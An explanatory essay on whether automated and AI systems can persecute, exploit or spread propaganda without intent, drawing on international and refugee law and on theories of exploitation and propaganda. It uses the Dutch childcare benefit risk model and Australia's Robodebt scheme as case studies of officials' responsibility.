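# Harm from AI systems without malice: persecution, exploitation and propaganda, and who answers for them

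## What persecution, exploitation and propaganda mean, and whether each requires intent

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and the simpler automated systems that came before them, can contribute to wrongs that critics call persecution, propaganda and exploitation. A welfare agency's software can flag innocent families for fraud and cut off their income. A social network's ranking program can show calls for violence to millions of people, and a pricing program can charge tenants more than they would pay in a competitive market. The three terms suggest a human wrongdoer, but the software does not hate anyone and is probably not aware of anything.

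Part of the difficulty is that some verbs describe only what happened to the victim, while others also describe the state of mind of whoever did it. A falling tree can kill a man but cannot murder him, and an out-of-date map can mislead a driver but cannot lie to him. If "persecute" is like "kill", a machine without hostility or consciousness can persecute people. If it is like "murder", the machine can at most cause the harm, and the persecutor, if there is one, must be a person behind it. The same question applies to exploiting people and spreading propaganda. The answers differ, largely because courts and philosophers wrote their definitions for different purposes.

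### Consciousness, goals, intent and malice

Saying that an AI system "didn't mean any harm" can deny at once that it is conscious, that it has a goal and that it intended the result. Being conscious means having experiences. A goal, in the thin sense that engineers use, doesn't require consciousness. A thermostat has one when it holds a room at 20 degrees, and so does a chess program when it picks the moves that raise its estimated chance of winning. Intent is having a result as one's aim, and whether a machine can have it depends on what counts as an aim. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a thing really has beliefs and desires if treating it as though it had them reliably predicts its behaviour. Others require more, such as an understanding of what the result would mean for the people affected. Even by Dennett's looser test, though, a program that engineers tuned for clicks would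 be aiming at clicks, not at any injury that came with them.

Malice is hostility towards the person harmed, or a wish to harm them. People, too, can intend harm without malice. A contract killer intends the death but may feel nothing about the man he shoots.

Lawyers rank the states of mind that matter for fault. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a model for state legislatures, lists purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence, from most to least culpable. Strict liability, which requires none of them, ranks below all four. Suppose carbon monoxide leaks from a tenant's boiler into her flat and makes her ill.

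- **Intent:** the landlord blocked the flue so that the fumes would poison her. He may have had nothing against her and simply wanted the flat back, which would make this intent without malice.
- **Knowledge:** he bricked up the flue to finish an extension, certain that the fumes would reach her bedroom, though he would have been glad if they had not.
- **Recklessness:** a plumber told him that the flue had cracked and might leak, and he decided to leave it until spring.
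- **Negligence:** he never gave the flue a thought, although any careful landlord would have had it inspected.
- **Strict liability:** he had it inspected every year, a part failed without warning, and the law makes him pay for her treatment anyway.

The tenant is equally ill in every version of the case. Only the landlord's state of mind changes, and it doesn't matter under strict liability, which is why some legislatures have extended rules of this kind to software. Nobody would assign a degree of fault to the boiler, but it is more tempting to assign one to an AI system, because its behaviour can go beyond what anyone foresaw. Some philosophers worry that this creates a "responsibility gap", in which a machine does harm and no person can fairly be blamed.

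### The people behind a system and the sources of its power

Several parties are usually involved when an AI system harms someone. The developer builds the system, the deployer puts it to work in an organisation or a service, and the user operates it or relies on its output. When a software firm sells a fraud-scoring program to a welfare agency, the firm is the developer, the agency is the deployer, and the caseworker who reads the score is the user. One company can hold more than one of these roles, for example by running its own chatbot. The parties also know different things. The firm may know the program's error rate without knowing anything about the families, and the caseworker who meets them may never have heard of the error rate, so the two can easily differ in their degree of intent.

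How much harm a program can do without ill will depends on its access, authority, objective and scale. Its access is what it can reach, such as tax records, bank details or a live connection to the internet. Its authority is how far people act on its output. A score that stops a payment overnight has more authority than one that a caseworker weighs against an interview. Its objective is what its designers optimise it for, and a program tuned to recover money will flag different families from one tuned to avoid false accusations. Its scale is the number of people it affects. A caseworker who wrongly flags 1 per cent of 300 files a year flags three people in error. A program with the same error rate and a million files wrongly flags 10,000, and if a single rule causes the errors, those people may well share a nationality or postcode.

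### Persecution

In everyday use, persecution is severe harm or a denial of rights that people suffer because of who they are or what they believe. International criminal law defines it to punish persecutors and refugee law to protect their victims, and the two treat the persecutor's intent differently.

The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that founded the International Criminal Court (ICC), lists persecution among the crimes against humanity. Article 7(1)(h) covers persecution of any identifiable group on political, racial, national, ethnic, cultural, religious or gender grounds, or on other grounds universally recognised as impermissible under international law. It applies only in connection with another act or crime that the treaty lists. Article 7(2)(g) defines persecution as the "intentional and severe deprivation of fundamental rights" because of a group's identity, in breach of international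 law. The deprivation must also be part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians that furthers the policy of a state or organisation, and the accused must know of the attack. Under Article 30, the treaty's general rule on intent and knowledge, a person intends a consequence if he means to cause it or is aware that it will follow in the ordinary course of events. That definition would cover a landlord who bricked up a flue knowing that the fumes would kill his tenant, even if he did not want the tenant dead.

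For persecution, however, courts also require an intention to discriminate. The tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and for Rwanda developed the test over many appeals, and their successor, the International Residual Mechanism for Criminal Tribunals (IRMCT), keeps a database of the rulings. Under the settled wording in the IRMCT's *Constitutive elements*, an act or omission must discriminate in fact and deny or infringe a fundamental right. The perpetrator must also have acted "deliberately with the intention to discriminate" on grounds of race, religion or politics.

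The conduct element of persecution can include acts that are not international crimes in themselves, provided that, alone or together, they are as grave as the other crimes against humanity. In principle, a series of administrative measures could qualify.

The mental element of persecution is stricter, because it requires an intention to discriminate. In 2014 appeal judges reviewed the conviction of Vlastimir Đorđević, a senior Serbian police official, for persecution that included the destruction of Kosovo Albanian mosques. According to the judgment, as reproduced by the Case Matrix Network, which compiles international case law for practitioners, the crime has two mental requirements. Reckless disregard of a substantial likelihood of damage was enough for the destruction itself, but not for the 
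intention to discriminate, which had to be shown as well. Judges may infer that intention from the circumstances, but not directly from the generally discriminatory character of an attack. By the same reasoning, a program whose errors fall mostly on one minority would give a prosecutor some initial evidence of intent, but not enough to prove it.

None of this requires malice. The appeal rulings in the IRMCT's *Motive* repeatedly separate intent from motive, and hold that a participant in a joint criminal plan need not feel personal satisfaction or enthusiasm. A clerk who strikes people off a ration list because of their religion has the intent that the crime requires, even if he cares only about his promotion.

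The victim does not have to belong to the targeted group, either. In July 2025 the ICC convicted Alfred Yekatom and Patrice-Edouard Ngaïssona, two leaders of the Anti-Balaka, a mainly Christian armed group in the Central African Republic. One count concerned seven people whom Yekatom's men had seized on suspicion of links to the Seleka, a mainly Muslim rival. Some of the seven were not Muslims, but the judges still found persecution on religious grounds because the captors had taken them all for Muslims (Biazatti, 2025, *The Crime of Persecution in Yekatom and Ngaïssona*). Biazatti criticises the judges for treating the political assumption that every Muslim supported the Seleka as mere background, when the ICC had convicted Dominic Ongwen of political persecution on the same kind of assumption about Ugandans living in government camps. On either ground, the test is the identity that the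 perpetrator attributes to the victim, so a false label is no defence. But somebody must have acted on the label with the purpose of discriminating, and a label that a program generated would not supply that purpose.

Under the 1951 Refugee Convention, a person qualifies for protection if he has a well-founded fear of persecution "for reasons of" race, religion, nationality, membership of a particular social group or political opinion. Refugee law has no defendant, and nobody goes to prison because of a finding of persecution. In this setting, Australian judges had to decide whether persecution requires hostility.

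Chen Shi Hai was born in 1996 in Australia's Port Hedland immigration detention centre, where his parents were waiting to be sent back to China. The Chinese authorities had refused the couple permission to marry in 1989 because they were too young. The couple had a son in 1990 and a daughter in 1992, and reached Australia by boat with their son in 1994, but Australia refused them protection. Chen was a third child under China's one-child policy, and his parents' union was unauthorised. In China that made him one of the *hei haizi*, or "black children", black in the sense of "black market". An application for refugee status was made on his behalf alone, and he was three and a half years old when the case ended.

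The Refugee Review Tribunal accepted nearly all of the boy's claim. It found that "black children" were a social group, that in China he would go without education, food and all but very basic health care, and that this amounted to persecution. It still turned him down, finding that the treatment would not "result from any malignity, enmity or other adverse intention towards him", because the Chinese authorities meant only to penalise parents who had children outside the guidelines. On the Tribunal's reasoning, he faced persecution *because of* his membership of the group, in a strictly causal sense, but not *for reasons of* it.

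Robert French, a Federal Court judge, thought this was wrong in law. On appeal, two of three judges restored the tribunal's decision, holding that the boy would suffer because of his parents' conduct and not because he was a "black child". In April 2000 the High Court of Australia reversed that ruling in *Chen Shi Hai v The Minister for Immigration and Multicultural Affairs* (2000), with all five judges finding for the child.

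They reasoned roughly as follows. The one-child policy bound everyone, and enforcing a general law is not ordinarily persecution. But the child had broken no rule. The measures against him applied to "black children" and not to other children, so he faced them because of the circumstances of his birth. A state may treat groups differently when the treatment is appropriate to a legitimate aim. However, denying a child food, medical care or schooling ordinarily departs so far from civilised standards that it is persecution even when the aim is legitimate. Saying that his parents had broken the policy was just another way of saying that he was a "black child", and their poverty meant only that they could not lessen the effects of the measures on him.

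The joint judgment said that persecution does not require enmity, though enmity makes the reason for it easier to identify. Persecution may come from "the highest of motives", including a wish to benefit the victims. The judges quoted with approval French's view that persecution can proceed "coolly, efficiently and with no element of personal animus", and that attributing enmity to governments and institutions "risks a fictitious personification of the abstract and the impersonal". Michael Kirby, who wrote separately, added that a court in the country of refuge can hardly investigate how officials abroad feel, least of all about an infant they have never heard of.

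The case has limits. The High Court assumed that the treatment amounted to persecution because the minister had never contested that finding. French also kept a mental link of a kind, since in his view something must still connect the persecution to the victim's attribute. In Chen's case the connection was official practice, which singled out children like him regardless of what any official felt. The judges remarked that a law that looks neutral may also "operate discriminatorily" in its effects, but they did not have to decide when that becomes persecution. That is the harder question when a program burdens a group without ever mentioning it.

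Persecution can even occur for a reason that the attacker does not share. Kirby quoted an example from the British judge Lord Hoffmann, in which a gang working for a business rival wrecks a Jewish shop in Germany in 1935. The gang's motives are commercial, but it dares to attack because it knows the authorities will not protect a Jew. Hoffmann considered this persecution on grounds of race because the authorities withheld protection on those grounds.

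American courts have reached a similar position, though less smoothly. The US statute covers persecution "on account of" the same five grounds. Jairo Elias-Zacarias was eighteen when two armed guerrillas came to his home in Guatemala and pressed him to join them. He refused, fearing government reprisals, and fled. The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Immigration and Naturalization Service v. Jairo Jonathan Elias-Zacarias* (1992), ruled against him by six votes to three. It held that the persecution had to be on account of the victim's political opinion, not the guerrillas'. Because "the statute makes motive critical", he had to offer at least circumstantial evidence that they would pursue him because of his opinion. Justice Stevens, dissenting, considered refusing to take sides a political opinion in itself, and would not have required proof of exactly why the guerrillas would act.

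In *Matter of Acosta* (Interim Decision 2986, 1985), the Board of Immigration Appeals, the highest administrative body for such cases, defined persecution as harm inflicted on someone "in order to punish him" for a belief or characteristic. Under that definition, the persecutor also had to want to punish. Alla Pitcherskaia, a Russian, later testified that the militia had repeatedly arrested her, threatened to confine her in a psychiatric institution and forced her into "therapy" for being a lesbian. The Board used the definition against her, reasoning that the doctors had meant to cure her.

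In *Alla Konstantinova Pitcherskaia v. Immigration and Naturalization Service* (1997), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit rejected the Board's requirement of an intent to punish. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that punishment implies a belief that the victim has done wrong, whereas persecution requires only that the perpetrator cause suffering or harm. Motive matters only because it links the harm to the victim's characteristic, which is how she reconciled the ruling with *Elias-Zacarias*. The court sent the case back to the Board without granting asylum, and it openly disagreed with the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, which had kept the requirement. The Ninth Circuit's view seems better, because under the Board's reading a state could exclude its worst treatment of a minority from the definition by calling it medicine.

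### Exploitation

Wertheimer and Zwolinski (2001), in *Exploitation*, define exploiting people as taking unfair advantage of them. The difficulty is in defining "unfair". In a 1996 book of the same title, Alan Wertheimer argues that the terms of a particular deal are unfair when the price differs from what a hypothetical competitive market would produce.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) traces a version of the idea of exploitation to a tract that John Locke wrote in 1661. Locke thought that a merchant who sells corn at a high price in famine-struck Dunkirk does no wrong, so long as that is the going rate there and buyers can afford it. But he thought a seller takes unfair advantage if he charges the captain of a ship in distress 5,000 pounds for an anchor that usually sells for 100, because he knows the captain will have to pay. The captain may still benefit,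 since he saves his ship. Philosophers call such cases mutually beneficial exploitation, and most of them think the wrong lies in the unfairness of the bargain.

On this account, we can measure the unfairness without knowing the seller's attitude. The overcharge is 4,900 pounds whether he gloats, pities the captain, or lets a program that detects distress calls set the price. Someone does have to gain, and "taking" advantage suggests that the gainer is at least responding to the other's weakness, as Locke's seller was. Philosophers still disagree about how much an exploiter's attitudes matter.

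On structural accounts, the unfairness of exploitation lies in the rules under which people deal with one another, so there need not be an exploiting individual. Karl Marx's account is the best known. He divided the working day into a part in which workers produce the equivalent of their own wages and a part in which they produce surplus value, which the owner keeps. The rate of exploitation is the ratio S/V, where S is the surplus value and V is the value of the labour power that the wages buy. If six hours of a twelve-hour day cover the wages, the rate is 6/6, or 100 per cent. The employer's attitude does not affect the rate, which is the same for one who likes his workers and pays the market wage as for one who despises them. Marx remarked in the preface to *Capital* that he, less than anyone, could hold individuals responsible for relations that had made them what they were.

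Marx's arithmetic rests on the theory that labour is the source of all value, which economists have largely abandoned. The philosopher G. A. Cohen tried to save the conclusion by arguing that workers need only create the things that have value, not the value itself. His version still has a problem with compulsion, because a person with a welfare safety net who works only for spending money can receive an unfair wage even though nobody forced her to work. Taxes that support children also take part of what workers produce, and few would call that exploitation. The structural idea can survive without Marx's version of it. *Exploitation and Unjust Structures* (2025) objects that applied philosophers have often defined exploitation one transaction at a time, leaving the social setting out of the explanation of why it is wrong. Defenders of the narrower approach answer that an unjust background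 does not show that a particular firm is exploiting anyone in a particular contract. Both sides have a point because they address different questions. Wertheimer's benchmark is suited to checking a single rent or price, but it is much less useful for judging a market in which everyone pays the going rate and the rules themselves produced that rate.

### Propaganda

Propaganda serves a political cause by bypassing or distorting its audience's reasoning. The philosopher Sheryl Tuttle Ross gave an influential definition in a 2002 article on propaganda and art. She defines propaganda as a message that is epistemically defective, meaning false, inappropriate or misleadingly connected to other beliefs. Someone must use it intending to persuade a socially significant group of people on behalf of a political institution, organisation or cause. She does not also require an intention to deceive, so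 a true believer can be a propagandist.

Jason Stanley's *How Propaganda Works* (2015) emphasizes the effect that a contribution to public debate tends to have. Among the types Stanley describes, supporting propaganda promotes an ideal by emotional or other non-rational means, while undermining propaganda is presented as embodying an ideal but tends to erode it, as when talk of public safety makes a minority less safe. Speakers can spread undermining propaganda sincerely because a flawed ideology hides the contradiction from them. Propaganda can also be true, as when Stanley imagines a non-Muslim politician in the United States saying that there are Muslims among us, which works as a warning.

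The Central African conflict shows how Ross's and Stanley's definitions can classify the same story differently. Biazatti reports that the ICC found Anti-Balaka leaders used propaganda to link all Muslims to the Seleka's atrocities, in a country where Christians and Muslims had lived together peacefully. The leaders easily meet Ross's definition. But a villager might have believed them and repeated the story to a neighbour only to warn him. He would not have been trying to sway a socially significant group on behalf of a cause, so on Ross's account he looks more like a carrier of other people's propaganda than a propagandist. On Stanley's account, the story is still propaganda, however sincere he is, if it passes for a defence of the community's safety while eroding that safety.

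A chatbot that repeats a state's talking points is in some ways like the villager, though it has less of an inner life. To apply Ross's definition, we have to look to whoever wrote the material and hoped it would spread. Stanley's definition lets us judge the text by what it tends to do, but his examples all have human speakers, and it is reasonable to doubt whether a machine's answer to a private question is a contribution to public debate.

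The choice of definition therefore determines what an investigator has to show. An ICC prosecutor who can prove that a program stripped a minority of its benefits must also prove that a developer, deployer or user meant to discriminate. An asylum judge who follows *Chen Shi Hai* needs a reason that links the harm to the group, and may find it in a written rule even if its drafters thought the rule humane. An economist can establish an overcharge by comparing a rent with the competitive price, without asking what the landlord or the firm that wrote the landlord's software intended.

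## False fraud accusations and false debts in Dutch and Australian welfare

Welfare agencies can stop a family's income or send it a bill, so an error in their software can quickly become an official demand for money. In the 2010s the Dutch tax administration and Australia's Department of Human Services both used software to look for overpayments, and both claimed large sums from people who owed little or nothing. The Dutch program was a machine-learning model that ranked families by risk, while the Australian one did simple division. Both affairs have continued for years after the software was last used, and in March 2026 Australian investigators were still revising their findings about what officials had known.

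### The Dutch risk model

The Dutch state pays part of working parents' childcare costs. About 583,000 households were receiving this benefit in 2020, when Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, reported on how the tax administration handled their data. Honest mistakes are common because parents get the money in advance, based on their own estimates of income and hours of care, and the administration settles the exact amount afterwards.

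In 2013 Dutch media revealed that a gang had brought people from Bulgaria to register briefly at Dutch addresses and claim benefits, and parliament demanded a tougher line on fraud. The same year the tax administration introduced a risk classification model for childcare benefit. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) defines it as a system for scoring applications by their risk of inaccuracy. The model was self-learning. It used earlier applications that staff had marked correct or incorrect to work out how much each fact about a family should count, and it could change these weights as new examples came in. A civil servant checked the highest-scoring applications by hand.

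DutchNews.nl's *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021) reported that researchers had found the category "Dutch citizenship: yes/no" in the model. Applicants without Dutch citizenship received higher scores. The data protection authority found that nationality was used this way from at least March 2016 to October 2018. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) says discrimination was central to the design from 2013 onwards.

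Even without that input, a flag from the model would have been weak evidence of fraud, because fraud is rare. Suppose that 100,000 people claim a benefit and 1 per cent of them, or 1,000 people, commit fraud. A model flags 2,000 claimants who are five times as likely to be guilty as the average claimant, which is a respectable result statistically. Only 5 per cent of those flagged, or 100 people, are guilty. The other 1,900 are innocent, and the model misses 900 of the 1,000 fraudsters.

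The same model can look excellent in a sales presentation because it classifies 97.2 per cent of the 100,000 people correctly (the 100 guilty people it flags and the 97,100 innocent people it leaves alone). But a program that never flagged anybody would be 99 per cent accurate. A better model would flag fewer innocent people, but even a perfect ranking would put 1,000 of them on a list of 2,000, because there are only 1,000 fraudsters to find. The harm to them depends on how the agency uses the list. An innocent family loses a quarter of an hour if a caseworker rings to ask for a receipt, but it may lose its childcare if the agency stops the payments first.

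The Dutch model flagged applications for likely inaccuracy, which is much more common than fraud, so a larger share of the flagged applications probably contained a mistake. This greater accuracy did not necessarily make the flags safer, because a reviewer would often find an error in a flagged file, and an agency that expected fraud could take the error as proof of it.

The checks also fell disproportionately on people of foreign descent. Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, published odds ratios for this group under several of the tax administration's methods. For the risk model, the ratio was 8.39 in 2014 and 5.74 in 2018. An odds ratio approximates "times as likely" only when selection is rare. If the model selected 1 per cent of the other applicants (odds of 1 to 99), a ratio of 8.39 would mean it selected about 7.8 per cent of those of foreign descent.

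The citizenship question can't account for this whole gap, because many people of foreign descent in the Netherlands are Dutch citizens. Some of the other inputs presumably acted as proxies, Amnesty International's term for neutral-looking features, such as a postcode, that correlate with nationality or ethnicity. The ratios show who bore the burden of the checks, but on their own they don't prove that the burden was undeserved, because they don't measure how often each group made mistakes.

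A self-learning model can also generate data that seem to confirm its own predictions, and Amnesty International describes such a "discriminatory loop" in the Dutch case. Suppose that 10,000 of 100,000 claimants are not citizens and that everyone makes mistakes at the same rate. The agency checks 1,000 non-citizens and 1,000 citizens, and finds 50 mistakes in each group. Its records now show 50 mistakes for 10,000 non-citizens and 50 for 90,000 citizens, which makes non-citizens look nine times as risky. A model that learns from those totals will select even more non-citizens for checks. Designers can avoid this by comparing only the files that staff checked, or by adding random checks.

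### How a Dutch flag became a debt

Checking flagged files by hand was the obvious safeguard for innocent people, but Amnesty International found that the civil servant who did this received no information about why a file's score was high. The reviewer therefore couldn't tell whether an odd invoice or a foreign passport had caused the flag, and had only a vague warning that something must be wrong.

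The next step, a recovery rule, involved no software. Parents had to pay a share of the childcare bill themselves and be able to prove it. If they fell short, the tax administration reclaimed the whole year's benefit, not just the part that matched the shortfall. For example, on a bill of €10,000 of which the state should pay 90 per cent, a parent owes €1,000. If she could prove only €800, a proportional rule would give her 90 per cent of the €9,800 that she and the state had demonstrably paid, or €8,820, and she would return €180. Under the all-or-nothing rule she had to return €9,000. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld this reading of the law for years, until October 2019.

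Officials could also record that a parent had acted with "intent or gross negligence". Parents given this label could not get the usual repayment plan, which might have let them pay off the debt at a pace they could afford. Equinet gives an odds ratio of 6.99 for the label in 2014, so officials applied it, too, mostly to one part of the population.

The affair harmed tens of thousands of parents, many of whom faced debts of tens of thousands of euros. Families lost jobs and homes, and people fell ill. Between 2015 and 2020, the authorities took more than 1,100 children of affected parents into care, according to a later count by Statistics Netherlands. The count can't show how many of those placements the debts caused.

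In December 2021 Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens fined the finance minister €2.75 million. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, a public body may process personal data when its public task requires it. The authority found no such justification for keeping the second nationality of Dutch citizens on file until June 2020, for using nationality in the risk model, or for using it in the search for organised fraud. It had already called the processing discriminatory. It did not have to show that any official disliked foreigners, whereas a prosecutor trying to prove persecution would have to show that someone intended to discriminate. In April 2022 it added a fine of €3.7 million, again paid by one part of the state to another, because the administration had put more than 270,000 people on a blacklist, often without good grounds.

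By then the model was no longer in use. Staff had stopped using it in November 2019 because they needed the time to deal with a growing pile of objections and complaints, not because anyone had ruled against it. Managers shut it down for good in July 2020, when they concluded that it did not meet GDPR requirements.

### Robodebt and the averaging formula

Australian law sets benefits by the fortnight. Recipients report what they earned each fortnight, and their payments fall as their earnings rise, so that the money arrives when they are short of it. Employers, however, report pay to the tax office for the whole year or for whatever part of it they specify. Between 2015 and 2019, the Department of Human Services handled this mismatch through a scheme that Australians came to call Robodebt.

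The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former Queensland chief justice Catherine Holmes, reconstructed how the scheme worked. According to the overview of its findings, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the process ran roughly as follows.

1. The department took the employer's figure for a recipient's pay from tax records and compared it with what the recipient had declared.
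2. If the two differed, the department sent a letter telling the recipient to go online and explain.
3. If she did not reply, could not explain the difference or simply agreed with the employer's figure, the software spread that figure evenly over the fortnights in the period.
4. Wherever the averaged amount was high enough to reduce the benefit, the software treated the reduction as an overpayment.
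5. The department claimed the money back, in some cases with a 10 per cent penalty. It could cut current benefits, send debt collectors or seize a tax refund.

For example, a woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, lose her job, and claim benefits from January to June, truthfully reporting that she has no earnings in those months. Her pay for the year is 13 × A$2,000, or A$26,000. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 of income during the 13 fortnights when she had no work.

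The size of the resulting debt depends on the benefit rules. Suppose, for simplicity, that the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight and that she loses 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100. With imaginary earnings of A$1,000 a fortnight, she would lose A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 over the half-year, and a 10 per cent penalty would bring the bill to A$6,435. She actually owes nothing, because averaging has moved half of her wages into months when she had none.

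If the employer had reported that she worked only from July to December, averaging her income over those six months would have produced no debt. But employers only had to specify the financial year, and exact dates would not have helped much for someone with irregular shifts. Writing in Austaxpolicy, an expert who advised the royal commission singled out students as a group for whom the method fails, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. Averaging could also err in a recipient's favour, for instance by diluting a large payment that she had concealed.

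Recipients could in theory correct the figures, but the department had made this difficult. It asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. It sent letters to old addresses. According to the overview reprinted by Tasmanian Times, the designers deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. Some recipients logged on and correctly confirmed their annual total, without being warned that this would trigger averaging. In the 2015 pilots only about 40 per cent of people made contact, so the department had good reason to expect that most debts would be based on averages.

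When six recipients brought a class action, the government admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts calculated from averaged tax data. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, Murphy (2021) put the unlawful claims at no less than A$1.763 billion, against about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this from some 381,000 of them. On average, it demanded around A$4,100 from each person and took nearly A$2,000 from each who paid, all of whom had needed income support. Two young men, the sons of Jenny Miller and Kath Madgwick, died by suicide after receiving Robodebt notices.

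### What Australian officials knew

In late 2014, before Robodebt started, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned the people building it that averaging might not be consistent with the law, because the law required the use of actual fortnightly income. In February 2015 officials at Human Services acknowledged in a paper to ministers that the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, signed the paper on 20 February, agreeing that the two departments should work on the necessary changes.

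By 3 March the proposal for Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging. It said that no legislation was needed and, falsely, that the way of assessing income would stay the same. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March. In the overview that Tasmanian Times reprinted, Holmes found it "not credible" that anyone closely involved could have believed that the plan had fundamentally changed. The proposal kept the target of 866,857 reviews and most of the savings.

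A second chance to stop the scheme came after bad publicity in the summer of 2016–17, when the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against federal agencies, opened an inquiry. The Department of Social Services obtained a new legal opinion more favourable to averaging. The royal commission later found that this opinion was wrong and resulted from pressure on the lawyer who wrote it. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the Ombudsman concluded in April 2017 that the system was operating lawfully. Averaging continued until shortly after September 2019, when the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, said that it did not comply with the law.

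Judgements of the officials' state of mind changed as more documents came out. In June 2021 Murphy thought it should have been obvious to ministers and senior officials that many recipients had no steady income, which suggests negligence. He saw little evidence that they had known the system was unlawful, and remarked that between a conspiracy and a stuff-up "one should usually choose a stuff up". Two years later the royal commission, which had obtained more than 958,000 documents from the government, wrote of "dishonesty and collusion" to conceal the scheme's lack of a legal basis. The Conversation's *Victims now know they were right about robodebt all along* reported that the commission also thought elements of misfeasance in public office "appear to exist". Misfeasance in public office is a civil wrong in which an official knowingly or recklessly exceeds their powers and causes harm.

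But knowing that a scheme may be illegal is different from wanting to hurt the people in it. Holmes wrote that officials had shown "an obliviousness to, or worse a callous disregard of" the fact that many recipients couldn't cope with an online system. Obliviousness would be negligence, and callous disregard would be recklessness. Neither requires ill will towards welfare recipients, although she severely criticised politicians who had encouraged it. The dishonesty that investigators later established was towards colleagues and an oversight body, and recipients suffered because it succeeded.

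### How much of the harm came from the software

One could object that the software hardly matters, because Dutch politicians and judges were responsible for the all-or-nothing rule, Australian officials chose averaging and hid it from Cabinet, and the computers just carried out instructions.

There is good evidence for this view in both countries. Amnesty International's *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), a question-and-answer sheet on its own report, calls the risk model a small, though important and neglected, part of the Dutch scandal. The highest odds ratio in Equinet's figures belongs to a team of officials, known as CAF, which pursued childcare agencies and other intermediaries it suspected of organising fraud. Its ratio in 2014 was 16.10, nearly twice the model's, so replacing the model with these investigators would hardly have made the system fairer.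 In 2015 the Australian department ran a manual version of Robodebt, in which staff used the same tax figures to raise a debt when a recipient did not respond.

The objection is right about where the injustice came from, but much weaker on how much of it there was. Australia had compared tax and welfare records for years before Robodebt. When the records didn't match, an officer reviewed the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, asked the employer for details. The department reviewed about 20,000 such files a year, choosing those where an overpayment seemed most likely. For Robodebt it planned 866,857 reviews covering three financial years, or about 289,000 for each year of records, more than 14 times as many. It could afford this only because software did the officers' work, and the promised savings depended on keeping people out of the process.

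The main change was in the authority given to a mismatch between two databases. Before 2015, officers treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Afterwards, it became a legal demand unless the recipient could disprove it. The data contained much the same errors as before, but these had done less damage when someone had to investigate before the state could claim a debt. Officials chose to remove that step and put the burden of proof on people who often could not meet it. Software made this cheap enough to apply to hundreds of thousands of people.

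Some of the errors came from the software rather than from policy. According to the overview reprinted by Tasmanian Times, the online system sometimes deleted income that people had declared. It also counted the same earnings twice when it failed to match two versions of an employer's name. The department had rushed the system into use without testing its screens on recipients.

Automation also made the harm easier to overlook. An officer who rings twenty employers and finds that most of the recipients were telling the truth will start to doubt the method. Once software sent out the letters, nobody in the department had to make those calls. *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (Garbutt-Young) reports that when the Federal Court judge Jonathan Beach approved the second class action settlement in June 2026, he criticised officials for being "insulated and detached" from the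 consequences of what they did. Character and office culture were partly responsible for that detachment, but the design of the system contributed to it.

The model's share of the harm is harder to isolate in the Netherlands. The model was decisive for a family that came under suspicion only because of its score. But the all-or-nothing rule probably contributed more to the total sum that families had to repay, since it turned small defects into large debts no matter how a file had reached the reviewer. Each made the other more harmful. A ranking that singled out people of foreign descent would have done limited harm if an error had cost a family €180 instead of €9,000, and choosing files at random would at least have spread the €9,000 debts more evenly.

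If authority was the main problem, better predictions are only a small part of the remedy. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made 57 recommendations, including a clear route for challenging automated decisions, explanations in plain language, publication of the business rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them, and a body with the power to audit such systems. Publication would have helped a great deal in the Australian case, because the formula was so simple that any welfare lawyer could have spotted the flaw by reading it. It would have helped less with the Dutch model, whose weights changed as it learned, although experts would easily have noticed that the model used citizenship.

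### Who answered for it

Dutch politicians accepted responsibility collectively. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which found that the affair had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It blamed the tax administration, ministers, parliament for passing harsh legislation, and the administrative courts for upholding it. The government of Mark Rutte resigned on 15 January 2021. In February 2024 a second parliamentary inquiry, into wider fraud policy, published *Blind to People and the Law*, which warned that such a scandal could happen again.

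Bill Shorten, then an Australian opposition politician, complained that no Australian minister had lost a job over Robodebt, while in the Netherlands "the entire Government stepped down" (Shorten, 2021). He had a partisan interest in the comparison, and the Dutch sanction was milder than it sounds. An election was due in two months anyway, and Rutte stayed on as caretaker, won the election and became prime minister again.

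No Dutch official went to trial. The finance ministry had itself reported possible offences to the public prosecution service, which announced in January 2021 that it would not open a criminal investigation. The tax administration, as part of the state, was immune from prosecution for its official tasks. Individual officials could be guilty of extortion in office only if they knew the money was not owed, and prosecutors saw insufficient grounds to suspect either that knowledge or deliberate discrimination. Court rulings upholding the all-or-nothing rule probably made such a case harder. In 2022 the government acknowledged institutional racism in the tax administration, a term that can apply to an organisation without identifying any individual as racist.

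The Dutch state offered each recognised victim a flat payment of €30,000. Parents whose losses were greater could ask for more, but the government has processed these claims slowly and was still working through them in 2025. In August 2025 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens urged the tax administration to draw up a plan for testing its automated selection tools against the law, including the GDPR's restrictions on fully automated decisions (*Verzoek tot het maken van een plan*). In May 2026 a Dutch commission called for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times.

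Australia, by contrast, investigated individuals. A taskforce of the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former public servants had breached their code of conduct 97 times, according to SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds*. Kathryn Campbell, who had headed the Department of Human Services, committed 12 of the breaches. These included failing to ensure that the department sought legal advice, and creating a culture in which staff could not properly raise problems.

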